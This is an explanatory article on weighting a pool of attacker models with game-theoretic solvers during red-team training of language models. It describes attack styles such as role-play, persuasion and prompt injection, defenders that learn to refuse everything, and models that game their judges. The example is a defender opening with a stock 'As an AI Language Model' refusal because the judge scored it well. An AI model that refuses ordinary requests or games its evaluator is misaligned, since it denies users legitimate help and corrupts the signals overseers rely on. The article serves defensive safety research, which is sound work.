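# Meta-game solvers for weighting attackers in the red-team training of language models

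## Training a language model against many attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. For a language model, this involves writing prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply or turn the model away from its user's task. At first people wrote these prompts by hand, which is slow and misses some attacks. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still had to take it down in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Developers now also train language models to write the attacks, then train the target model to withstand them.

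A developer who trains a model against attackers for a while ends up with several attacking models, or several families of attack, and has to decide how often to train against each. A meta-game solver takes a table of how each attacker fared against each version of the defending model, treats the table as a game between two sides, and computes a weight for each attacker that sets how often it is used. A simpler alternative is to skip the measurements and use all attackers equally often.

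### The training cycle

An attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a judge scores the reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker, the defender or both, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran this cycle with only the attacker learning. The defender was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A smaller model acted as judge by estimating how likely each reply was to be offensive, and the attacker's reward rose with that estimate. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew offensive replies. Afterward, the most aggressive version of the attacker drew them more than 40% of the time. The share of attempts that the judge marks as successes is called the attack success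 rate. Its accuracy depends on the judge, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed judge can miss whole kinds of failure.

Training the defender in the same cycle requires little beyond reversing the sign of the attacker's reward, as Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) did in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. However, a defender rewarded only for harmless replies can earn that reward by refusing every request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prevent this by having the attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look dangerous, and penalizing the defender for refusing them.

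In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) worked mainly on prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the defender reads, such as a web page or an email. They rewarded the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, and gave the attacker no reward for attacks that broke the rules of the exercise.

### Why one attacker is too few

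Reinforcement learning pushes an attacker towards whatever works, and the same trick keeps working against a defender that never changes. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse. In Perez and colleagues' most successful run, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it drew offensive answers. Ma and colleagues give a similar example, in which 54.7% of the prompts from an attacker trained against a fixed defender asked about stealing and 23.1% about killing.

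Liu and colleagues started an attacker from 1,000 different requests and trained it against a fixed defender. Its prompts drifted towards a few themes, such as running a disinformation campaign. When the defender learned at the same time, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse on a measure of similarity in meaning.

Mode collapse depends partly on training settings. Perez and colleagues penalised their attacker for straying too far from the model it started as, and with a somewhat stronger penalty its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) rewarded the attacker for variety within each batch of prompts. When they removed this reward, the attacker collapsed to a very narrow set of prompts, including one that was little more than "would you" repeated.

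A developer can keep a single attacker fairly broad by changing how it is rewarded. Wallace and colleagues want one attacker varied enough that nobody needs a collection of specialists, but they got closer to it by adding defenders. In their early runs against a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. It became more varied once it faced many defenders, each robust to different attacks. These experiments changed the defending side and did not compare a pool of attackers with one equally varied attacker, so the case for the pool is indirect in that respect.

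A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks may not withstand others. Ma and colleagues trained a defender against one fixed attacker and scored the resulting conversations on a toxicity scale where anything above zero counts as harmful. The defender averaged −9.65 against that attacker, but +7.43 against an attacker from a run that used pools of attackers and defenders. Narrow training may not explain the whole difference, because the fixed attacker had never gone through reinforcement learning, so the second attacker was probably stronger as well as different.

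A defender may also lose an old defence while it learns a new one, because once a style of attack disappears from training, the reward no longer depends on resisting it. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes this as a classic difficulty in co-evolution, where researchers evolve two or more populations against each other. A trait that seems useless at one stage disappears, and later turns out to matter again. The survey's account concerns co-evolution in general and is not evidence about language models. Co-evolution researchers addressed the problem by keeping an archive of old opponents, and a pool of attackers applies the same idea.

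### How often to use each attacker

Keeping old attackers requires little more than storage, but training against them takes computing time, and each conversation with one attacker leaves less time for the others. The developer therefore has to decide how often to use each attacker.

The simplest policy is to train against only the newest attacker. It needs no bookkeeping and puts all the effort on the latest weakness, but it does nothing to stop the defender from forgetting how to resist earlier attacks. A second policy, uniform sampling, draws every attacker in the pool with equal probability. This keeps old attacks in the training data, but it spends as much time on an attacker that the defender already beats as on one that still gets through. The third policy is to measure how each attacker does against each defender and compute the weights from the results. This puts the effort where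 the results show it is needed, but the measurements take extra compute.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) showed that these weighting rules are settings of a single training loop. The loop reduces to a different existing method when all the weight goes to the latest opponent, when it is spread equally over the earlier ones, and when it is taken from an equilibrium of the measured game. A developer can therefore change the weighting rule without changing the rest of the training.

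### A game with two attackers and two defenders

Suppose a developer has two attackers. One uses role-play (asking the model to speak as a character with no rules), and the other uses persuasion over several turns. The developer also has two versions of the defender, one trained against each attacker. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Defender R (trained on role-play) | Defender P (trained on persuasion) |
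|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacker | 10% | 50% |
| Persuasion attacker | 40% | 20% |

Each entry is the attacking side's payoff when that row meets that column. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each cell needs only one number. A pure strategy is the choice of a single row or column, and a mixed strategy, or mixture, is a random choice among them with fixed probabilities.

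A best response is the choice that does best against a given opponent. The defending side's best response to the persuasion attacker is P, which concedes 20% where R would concede 40%. The attacking side's best response to P is role-play, against which P concedes 50%. The best response to role-play is R, and the best response to R is persuasion again. No pair of pure strategies is therefore stable, and a developer who always responds to the newest attacker will alternate between P and R indefinitely.

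The circling stops when each side uses a suitable mixture of its strategies. If the attacking side uses role-play one third of the time and persuasion two thirds of the time, attacks succeed against defender R at a rate of ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 40% = 30%, and against defender P at a rate of ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%. The defending side therefore does equally well with either defender. If the defending side uses R and P half the time each, role-play and persuasion both succeed 30% of the time. Neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone, which makes this pair of mixtures a Nash equilibrium.

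The 30% is the minimax value of the game. The attacking side can guarantee itself at least that much whatever the defending side does, and the defending side can guarantee to concede no more. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, states the general rule for a table with entries *a*ᵢⱼ, where the row side plays row *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and the column side plays column *j* with probability *y*ⱼ. In the usual modern notation the value is

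$$v = \max_x \min_j \sum_i x_i a_{ij} = \min_y \max_i \sum_j a_{ij} y_j .$$

The left side is the best result the attackers can guarantee, the right side is the best the defenders can guarantee, and the two are equal by the minimax theorem.

If the two attackers in the same table are sampled uniformly, R concedes 25% on average and P concedes 35%, so a developer who goes by the average picks R. An adversary who notices can then use persuasion every time and succeed 40% of the time. The equal mixture of R and P concedes at most 30% to either attacker. Taken literally, though, it requires the developer to choose one of the two models at random for each conversation.

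The attackers' weights are easier to use, since they can serve directly as the frequencies with which a new defender meets each attacker in training. This defender may be better than both R and P. It then adds a column to the table, and the old equilibrium may no longer hold.

### Where the method comes from

In 1949 George W. Brown suggested finding the equilibrium of a payoff table by imitating repeated play. Each side in turn picks its best pure strategy against the mixture of everything the other side has played so far. Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages produced this way converge to the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game. The procedure is now known as fictitious play, although Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that players update their beliefs in a different order in the modern version than in the one Brown published in 1951.

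Brown's procedure works on a table that already exists. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) addressed games too large to write out in full. Its example is a robot that must cross a room where an opponent places hidden sensors. With two sensors and 100 possible positions, there are already 4,950 placements. The paper's double oracle algorithm starts with a few routes and a few placements and solves that small game. It then computes the best route against the current mixture of placements and the best placement against the current mixture of routes. It adds both to the game and repeats until neither search finds a new route or placement.

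The small game can stand in for the large one when few strategies matter. On one of their maps, a single sensor had 32 possible placements, and four of them carried 99% of the opponent's weight at the optimum. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the equilibrium uses every move, as Lanctot and colleagues note, so the algorithm has to list them all.

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind extended the double oracle from single moves to whole trained models, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response and simulated matches to fill in the payoff table, and the developer can choose any rule for turning the table into weights. The method was partly motivated by a narrowness similar to that seen in red teaming, as agents that learned side by side overfitted to one another and did worse with unfamiliar partners.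 The experiments used small grid-world games and poker.

Perez and colleagues suggested in 2022 that training attacker and defender together might make the defender much more robust, but they did not try it. The following year, Ma and colleagues formulated the problem as the Red Teaming Game and applied PSRO to it. To their knowledge, this was the first game-theoretic treatment of red teaming for language models.

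## The payoff table and what its entries should count

In the robot example of McMahan, Gordon and Blum, the cost of a route past a set of sensors follows from the map, so a program can calculate every entry of the table. No formula gives the success rate of one language model attacking another, so a developer has to measure it and decide beforehand what counts as a success. This decision can matter more than the choice of solver, because a table that counts only harmful replies favours a defender that never answers anything.

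### Measuring the entries

The developer fixes a set of requests, for instance 100 things that the defender should not help with. Each attacker turns every request into an attack, each defender replies, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. Each entry in the table is the share of one attacker's attacks that succeed against one defender. A new model adds a row or a column, and the old entries stay valid as long as the requests, the judge and the text generation settings stay the same. All attackers should work from the same requests, since some requests are easier to attack with than others.

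In the Red Teaming Game, Ma and colleagues let attacker and defender talk for three rounds. The opening prompt comes from a human-written set, and the attacker writes only the second and third prompts, so the first round measures the defender alone. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on human safety judgments, gives each reply a toxicity score, and the attacker's payoff is the sum of these scores over the three rounds. With this sum, unlike a success rate, two attackers that succeed equally often receive different payoffs if one draws replies that are more toxic, and a defender can gain by making an already safe reply score as even safer.

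The example below uses invented success rates for three attackers (A, B and C) against three defenders (D1, D2 and D3). Later sections use the same example.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each defender holds two of the attackers to 20% and has one weakness. D1 has the worst, conceding 80% to A, and D3 has the mildest, conceding 40% to C.

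If these were real measurements, each entry would carry a sampling error. For a true success rate *p* measured on *n* independent conversations, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 100, the standard error is about 0.05, so a second measurement of C against D3 could easily give 0.35 or 0.45. About one in twenty such measurements would miss the true rate by more than 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many conversations. These errors carry over into the weights a solver computes.

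The formula is too optimistic when the conversations resemble one another. Running 20 requests five times each produces 100 conversations, but they give less information about how the attacker would do on new requests than running 100 different requests once each.

### A defender that refuses everything

Suppose the developer adds a fourth defender, D4, that refuses every prompt. It never produces anything harmful, so every attacker's success rate against it is zero.

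| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every attacker scores lower against D4 than against D1, D2 or D3, so D4 dominates them and the defending side puts all its weight on D4. The value of the game drops to zero. Since all attackers fail equally against D4, any set of attacker weights belongs to an equilibrium. A solver will still return weights, but they depend only on how it breaks ties.

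When the entries are measured, the result can be worse than arbitrary, because labelling errors can determine the weights. If the judge wrongly marks two of A's 100 conversations with D4 as successes and makes no such mistake for B and C, A's entry becomes 0.02 and the only equilibrium gives A all the weight.

Ordinary safety training can produce a defender close to D4. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, which trains a model to stay safe when its internal activations are disturbed. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful replies. They also tested the models on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. After LLM-LAT training, the share of these prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. In a table that counts only harm, this version of Llama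 would dominate almost any useful defender.

Ma and colleagues saw the same pressure in the Red Teaming Game. Their defenders came to open with "As an AI Language Model" and then refuse, because the judge scored such replies higher than other safe ones. The researchers tried to filter refusals out of the scoring with a list of typical words, but the list missed many. They tested helpfulness separately, on ordinary instructions, and did not count it in the payoff. However, they also rewarded the defender during training for predicting ordinary text, which helps to preserve its general abilities and so gives some protection against useless defenders.

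### Making refusal costly

One remedy is to test each defender on harmless requests and add a penalty for those it refuses. If defender *j* refuses a share *h*ⱼ of them, the entry for attacker *i* becomes

$$a_{ij} + \lambda h_j ,$$

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the attack success rate and *λ* is the price of a needless refusal, measured in harmful replies. Suppose D1, D2 and D3 refuse no harmless requests and D4 refuses all of them. D4's column then contains *λ* three times. The best mixture of the other three defenders concedes about 0.31 to every attacker. If *λ* is below 0.31, D4 keeps all the weight, and if it is above 0.31, D4 gets none. Near that point a small change in the price reverses the result, and no measurement can set the price, because it expresses how much harm the developer would accept to avoid a useless model.

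The developer can still solve the table as a zero-sum game with this penalty included. The penalty depends only on the defender, so adding it to the attacker's payoff as well does not change how the attackers rank against any given defender.

Another remedy is to include harmless prompts among the attacks. In Liu and colleagues' game, the defender earns a fixed reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the reverse, so this part of the game remains zero-sum. But rewarding correct refusals does not guarantee a balanced model. When they left out the private reasoning step that normally precedes each reply, their Llama-3.1-8B defender answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

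The example could include a new row for an attacker, H, that sends only harmless requests made to look dangerous and succeeds each time the defender refuses. If D1, D2 and D3 refuse 10% of these requests and D4 refuses all of them, the new row is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. D4 no longer dominates, but it keeps about 17% of the defending side's weight because it blocks A, B and C completely, and the attacking side can exploit it only by using H, which does poorly against the other defenders.

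If every attacker must send harmless requests half the time, D4 concedes 0.5 to all of them. The best mixture of D1, D2 and D3 concedes only about 0.2, so D4 drops out of the defender's mixture. Liu and colleagues also make half of the starting requests harmless, and they reward the attacker for preserving the intent of each request it rewrites. Without that reward, an attacker could turn the harmless requests into harmful ones, and the defender would again lose little by refusing everything.

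### Separate payoffs for attacker and defender

A zero-sum payoff can also encourage attacks that a developer has no use for. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider a defender that is rewarded for complying with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones towards safe, related information. If the attacker receives the negative of that reward, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither compliance nor a good deflection. They argue that the attacker would settle for such attacks and that the defender would not become robust.

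Their alternative swaps the two criteria. The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish then helps neither side. A further check ensures that the attack keeps the meaning of the original request. Otherwise the attacker could replace a harmless question with another, and the judge, which sees only the original, would mistake a good answer to the new question for a deflection.

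A table built this way needs two numbers in each cell, and the game becomes general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Some guarantees from the zero-sum case no longer hold. In the invented table below, each cell gives the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second. The defender's payoff combines the usefulness of its answers with a penalty for harm.

| | Careful defender | Refusing defender |
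|---|---|---|
| Readable attacks | 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Scrambled attacks | 0.1, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Readable attacks against the careful defender form an equilibrium, because the attacker would get less by switching to scrambled text and the defender would get less by switching to refusal. Scrambled attacks against the refusing defender are also an equilibrium, because the defender would do worse by switching to careful answers and the attacker gets nothing from a refusing defender with either kind of attack. Both sides get higher payoffs in the first equilibrium, but a solver may return the second.

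A zero-sum game can also have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and combining the attacker's mixture from one with the defender's mixture from another still gives an equilibrium. In the table above, the equilibria have different values, and combining them this way can fail, since readable attacks against the refusing defender are not an equilibrium. The developer therefore needs an additional rule for choosing an equilibrium and has no single value for tracking whether the pool of defenders is improving.

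The minimax guarantee also weakens. The defender's equilibrium mixture is now a best reply only to an attacker with the payoff the developer wrote down, and a real adversary may want something else.

General-sum games are also harder to solve. Linear programming solves even a large zero-sum table quickly, but most computer scientists believe no fast method works for all general-sum tables. This rarely matters for a pool of ten or twenty models, because the table is small and measuring its entries takes far longer than solving it.

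Paulus and colleagues derive a single equilibrium for their game. The game penalizes each side for moving away from its starting model, so the defender has exactly one best way of replying to each prompt, and the attacker then has exactly one best way of choosing prompts. However, the derivation lets the defender's reply depend on the original request, but in training the defender receives only the attacker's rewritten version. It has to infer from that version whether the request was harmful, and the best inference depends on how the attacker behaves. The result does not carry over to a payoff table either, because the developer chooses a whole model before any prompt arrives.

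### Equilibria that include always refusing

A zero-sum game does not rule out useless defenders. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised version of Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues in which one model plays both attacker and defender. In this version, the defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, zero or more for a safe reply, and always zero for a refusal. For a harmful prompt, no safe reply can earn more than zero.

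An attacker that minimizes the defender's reward will send only harmful prompts. A defender that always refuses gets zero reward against this attacker, and so does an ideal defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers all others well. Neither can improve, so both belong to an equilibrium. They differ only on harmless prompts, which this attacker never sends. The value of the game is zero in both cases, so a developer could not distinguish the two defenders by the value alone.

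La Malfa and colleagues also examine what happens when the attacker changes slightly. If *V* is the defender's average reward, then for any two attackers π and π′ and any defender *D*,

$$|V(\pi, D) - V(\pi', D)| \le 2\, d(\pi, \pi') ,$$

where *d* is the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one attacker's distribution of prompts into the other's. If an attacker moves 5% of its probability from harmful prompts to harmless ones, the defender can gain at most 0.1 by starting to answer. Always refusing therefore remains close to optimal as long as harmless prompts are rare.

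Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee for the same idealised game relies on the same assumption as this result. They prove that at an equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. If it replied unsafely to even one, the attacker would send only that prompt and the defender would receive −1, so the defender could do better by refusing everything and receiving zero. The proof requires that refusal is always safe and carries no penalty. Under those conditions, refusing everything can itself be an equilibrium strategy.

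It is less clear how far the result applies to actual training. In practice, Liu and colleagues reward the defender less for refusing a harmless prompt than for answering it safely. In an appendix, they restate the game to exclude defenders that refuse harmless prompts and attackers that cannot produce harmless prompts. The safety proof then needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful prompts. In training, they enforce the limits on the attacker through rewards, so an attacker could still break them if doing so earned enough reward. The proof by La Malfa and colleagues is best read as a warning about payoffs that do not penalize refusal.

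Their experiments address a different problem. They argue that when one model plays both attacker and defender, an update that improves the defence also changes the attacker and can weaken it. They therefore kept a base model fixed and trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters, one for each role. They used Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless starting requests, and compared the results with Self-RedTeam. The rates at which the main models answered XSTest's harmless prompts show that none came close to refusing everything.

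| Model size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 96.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| 7 billion | 91.2% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| 14 billion | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Elsewhere it gives 91.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 98.0% for the 14-billion model, and it uses these higher figures to argue that separate adapters preserve helpfulness better. The figures in the table support this only for the smallest model. The effect on safety also shrinks as models get larger. On adversarial prompts from the WildGuard test set, separate adapters lowered the attack success rate on the 3-billion model from 28.2% to 12.2%, while Self-RedTeam lowered it to 23.4%. On the 14-billion model, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, with a rate of 11.6% compared with 13.1% for separate adapters.

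La Malfa and colleagues also measured a few entries of a payoff table for the two smaller model sizes, using 100 harmful requests per entry and GPT-5.4 as the judge. The attackers with separate adapters succeeded against the Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion. The Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against the other defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. If the conversations are independent, the 11-point gap at 3 billion parameters has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

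Both the attacker and the defender change between these entries, so it is unclear from them alone whether the attackers with separate adapters were stronger or the Self-RedTeam defenders were weaker. Against the same opponents, the original models, the attackers with separate adapters succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, and the Self-RedTeam attackers 18% and 9%. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the attackers.

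### Errors by the judge

More conversations reduce sampling error but don't correct the judge's labelling errors. If the judge misses the same share of harmful replies in every cell and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones, the differences between entries shrink but the equilibrium weights stay the same. Errors that favour one model can change the weights. Suppose the judge misses half of D3's harmful replies because D3 adds polite warnings to them. D3's column falls to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so D3 appears at least as safe as D1 and D2 against every attacker, and all the attacking side's weight moves to C.

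Ma and colleagues give an example of such a bias in an appendix. They asked three chatbots for a news headline about Donald Trump and scored the replies with two judges. Their own toxicity model gave the replies 15, 7 and 12, all on the harmful side of zero. Perspective API, a widely used detector of abusive text, flagged none of them. The replies were ordinary headlines on subjects such as a trade deal with China, so their own model looks mistaken in these cases, though Ma and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that people have no single standard of toxicity. Three replies on one topic cannot show how common the problem is, but they illustrate how an attacker could raise its entries throughout the table by asking about politics, without drawing out anything harmful.

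The amount of data used to train the judge also affected how the attacker and defender trained. Ma and colleagues trained one toxicity model on 300,000 examples and another on 30,000 from the same collection. The model trained on the smaller set overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its examples that do not hold elsewhere, and it gave much more extreme scores. Attacker and defender improved in turn at a moderate pace with the better judge, but with the overfitted one training was much less stable and the models collapsed more severely onto a few kinds of output. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a poor judge distorts the models in the pool as well as the table that compares them.

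Judges can also have trouble with nonsense. One of the 7-billion-parameter models that La Malfa and colleagues trained broke down, and they report that models in this state typically write long rows of exclamation marks. Attacks on it still had success rates between 81% and 100% on the safety benchmarks. If its replies were mostly exclamation marks, the judges counted gibberish as harmful assistance, and an attacker could have earned a high payoff just by making the defender produce it.

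Paulus and colleagues ask the judge which of two replies is better, to make its task easier, since language models compare replies more reliably than they score them on an absolute scale. When they switched to a judge that scored each reply separately, training rewards were higher, but the finished defender did worse on tests of both safety and usefulness. They also show the judge only the original request and the replies, not the attack, which gives the attacker fewer ways to manipulate the verdict. A payoff table still needs a number in each cell, which a developer could get by comparing every reply with a fixed reference reply and recording how often the replies lose.

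Developers can also use a second judge to check whether results depend on the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues normally train and test with the same classifier, WildGuard, so their defender might have learned only to satisfy that classifier. They trained another defender with Qwen3Guard instead, and it scored better than the first on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some judged by WildGuard. For a payoff table, a developer can have a second judge relabel the stored conversations, which requires no new attacks, and compare the weights that result from each judge's labels.

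## Nash weights from a payoff table

Once the table is complete, a developer can compute the equilibrium weights by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The weights are easily mistaken for a ranking of the attackers, and a small error in the table can change them a great deal.

### The two linear programs

The attacking side looks for the weights *x*ᵢ that guarantee the highest success rate *v* against every defender:

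$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0 .$$

There is one inequality for each defender. The defending side looks for the weights *y*ⱼ that hold every attacker to the lowest possible rate *w*:

$$\min_{y,\,w}\; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} y_j \le w \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_j y_j = 1, \quad y_j \ge 0 .$$

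By the minimax theorem, *v* and *w* come out equal.

In the three-by-three example, every attacker succeeds 20% of the time except against one defender: A reaches 80% against D1, B reaches 60% against D2, and C reaches 40% against D3. Since the weights add up to 1, the attacking side's inequalities reduce to

$$0.2 + 0.6\,x_A \ge v, \qquad 0.2 + 0.4\,x_B \ge v, \qquad 0.2 + 0.2\,x_C \ge v .$$

If one left-hand side were higher than the others, the attacking side could raise the guarantee by moving some of that attacker's weight to the others. All three are therefore equal at the optimum, which makes *x*_B one and a half times *x*_A, and *x*_C three times *x*_A. The weights on A, B and C are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11 (about 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55), and the value is 17/55, or about 0.309. The table is symmetric, so the defending side's weights on D1, D2 and D3 are also 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.

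C is the weakest attacker but gets more than half the weight, because the weights equalize the defenders' failure rates. A adds 60 percentage points to D1's failure rate, but C adds only 20 to D3's, so C needs three times A's weight to raise D3's failure rate by the same amount. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rating a strategy by its weight in an equilibrium and rating it by its payoff there. The three attackers tie on payoff, since each succeeds 30.9% of the time against the equilibrium mixture of defenders.

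Equal weights produce a different picture:

| Weights on A, B and C | D1 concedes | D2 concedes | D3 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Nash | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

The defending side can hold the attackers' average payoff to 0.267 by choosing D3 when the attackers are weighted equally. No defender in the pool can hold it below 0.309 under the Nash weights, so a new defender that does so outperforms every existing one against that mixture.

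### Copies of an attacker

Pools tend to collect near-duplicates, because separate training runs often produce attacks that use the same trick. Suppose a second run produces an exact copy of A. Uniform sampling then gives A half the weight, and the defending side can hold attacks to 0.25 by choosing D3. With ten copies of A, C's share would fall to one twelfth and the guarantee to about 0.217.

The Nash weights of the two copies still add up to 2/11. Only their sum appears in the inequalities, so the solver treats them as one attacker and the value stays at 0.309. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) relied on this property in Nash averaging, which weights benchmark tasks by an equilibrium between agents and tasks. In one of the paper's examples, agent A has the best average over three tasks and agent C the worst. C excels at the third task, and adding a minor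 variant of it reverses the order of the averages. Marris and colleagues note that researchers in several fields have found the same property independently, including voting theorists, who call it independence of clones. The property also protects against manipulation, for example by someone who submits many similar prompts to a public leaderboard to help one model.

A solver uses only the success rates in the payoff table. If a role-play attacker and a persuasion attacker have identical rows, it treats them as copies even though their prompts have nothing in common. Balduzzi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the method cannot detect differences between tasks that don't affect how the agents in the table perform. A defender added later might handle role-play well and persuasion badly, but until then the table provides no basis for keeping both attackers.

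Measurement noise makes this worse. If the second copy of A scores 0.82 against D1 instead of 0.80 and the same elsewhere, it dominates the first copy, whose weight drops to zero. This is harmless for true copies, but when two different methods have similar results, a difference of two conversations in a hundred can remove one of them from training.

### Errors in the entries

If the developer measures C's success rate against D3 as 0.3 instead of 0.4, C's weight rises from 0.55 to 0.71. Surprisingly, C gains weight when it appears weaker, because the attacking side then needs more of C to put the same pressure on D3. With 100 conversations per entry, measurement errors of this size are not rare.

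Applied to the true table, the wrong weights make D1 and D2 concede 0.271 and D3 concede 0.341, so the attacking side's guarantee is 0.271. Equal weights, which need no measurements, guarantee 0.267, so the one bad entry removes nearly all the benefit of solving the game.

The weights can also jump when a payoff changes slightly. If C's measured rate against D3 were 0.21, C would get 96% of the weight. At 0.19 it would get none, because D3 would then do better against C than against A or B. The value of the game, which is the payoff that the weights guarantee, varies smoothly and would fall only from about 0.210 to 0.200. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, where a tiny change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium from an even split between two players to all the weight on one.

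Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, put a limit on the damage. If no entry is wrong by more than *ε*, then at an equilibrium of the measured table neither side could gain more than 2*ε* in the true game by switching to another member of its pool. They also bound the chance of staying within *ε*. For *K* independently measured success rates with *n* conversations each, the probability that every error is below *ε* is at least

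$$\left(1 - 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}\right)^K .$$

For the nine entries of the example, with 100 conversations each, this guarantees that every error is below 0.15 with 82% confidence. The possible gain is then 0.3, about as large as the value of the game itself. Getting every error below 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 1,170 conversations per entry, or more than 10,000 in total. The bound is conservative because it holds for any true rates, and typical errors are much smaller. Tuyls and colleagues had the same problem with real data from three versions of the Go program AlphaGo. With 63 to 133 games per pair, they could guarantee errors below 0.15 with only 78% confidence.

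Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, point out that a small error in one cell changes the game's value by the error times the product of the two models' weights, provided the same models keep positive weight. That product is 36/121, or about 0.30, for C against D3, but only 4/121, or about 0.03, for A against D1. A developer who can run extra conversations should therefore start with C against D3. They also prove a version of the 2*ε* bound that counts each error in proportion to the opponent's equilibrium weights. In 240 test runs on synthetic games, the tightest form of this bound averaged a quarter of the standard one.

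The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) calls an equilibrium "spurious" if it exists in the measured table but not in the true game. The developer can check for this with little compute by resampling the stored verdicts with replacement and solving the table again, a few hundred times, to see how much the weights vary. If C's weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the developer should not rely on its second decimal place when setting a training schedule.

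### When one attacker takes all the weight

Mixing is useful only if no single pair of models is stable. To check, the developer finds each attacker's lowest success rate and takes the highest of these, which is the most the attacking side can guarantee with one attacker. The developer then finds the highest success rate each defender concedes and takes the lowest of these, which is the best the defending side can guarantee with one defender. In the example, the two figures are 0.2 and 0.4. Because they differ, both sides gain by mixing, and the value of 0.309 lies between them.

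If the two figures are equal, the table has a saddle point, which is a pair of an attacker and a defender that are best responses to each other. Suppose further training raises C's success rate to 60% against D1 and 50% against D2 but leaves it at 40% against D3.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both guarantees are now 0.4. All the attacking weight goes to C and all the defending weight to D3, and neither side can improve its guarantee by mixing.

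When models differ mainly in overall strength, the Nash equilibrium normally puts all its weight on one attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if each result is simply one side's skill minus the other side's difficulty, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the most skilful agent and the hardest task, apart from ties. So if each new attacker in a red-team pool beats its predecessors against every defender, the solver will always select the newest attacker, which the developer could do without a payoff table.

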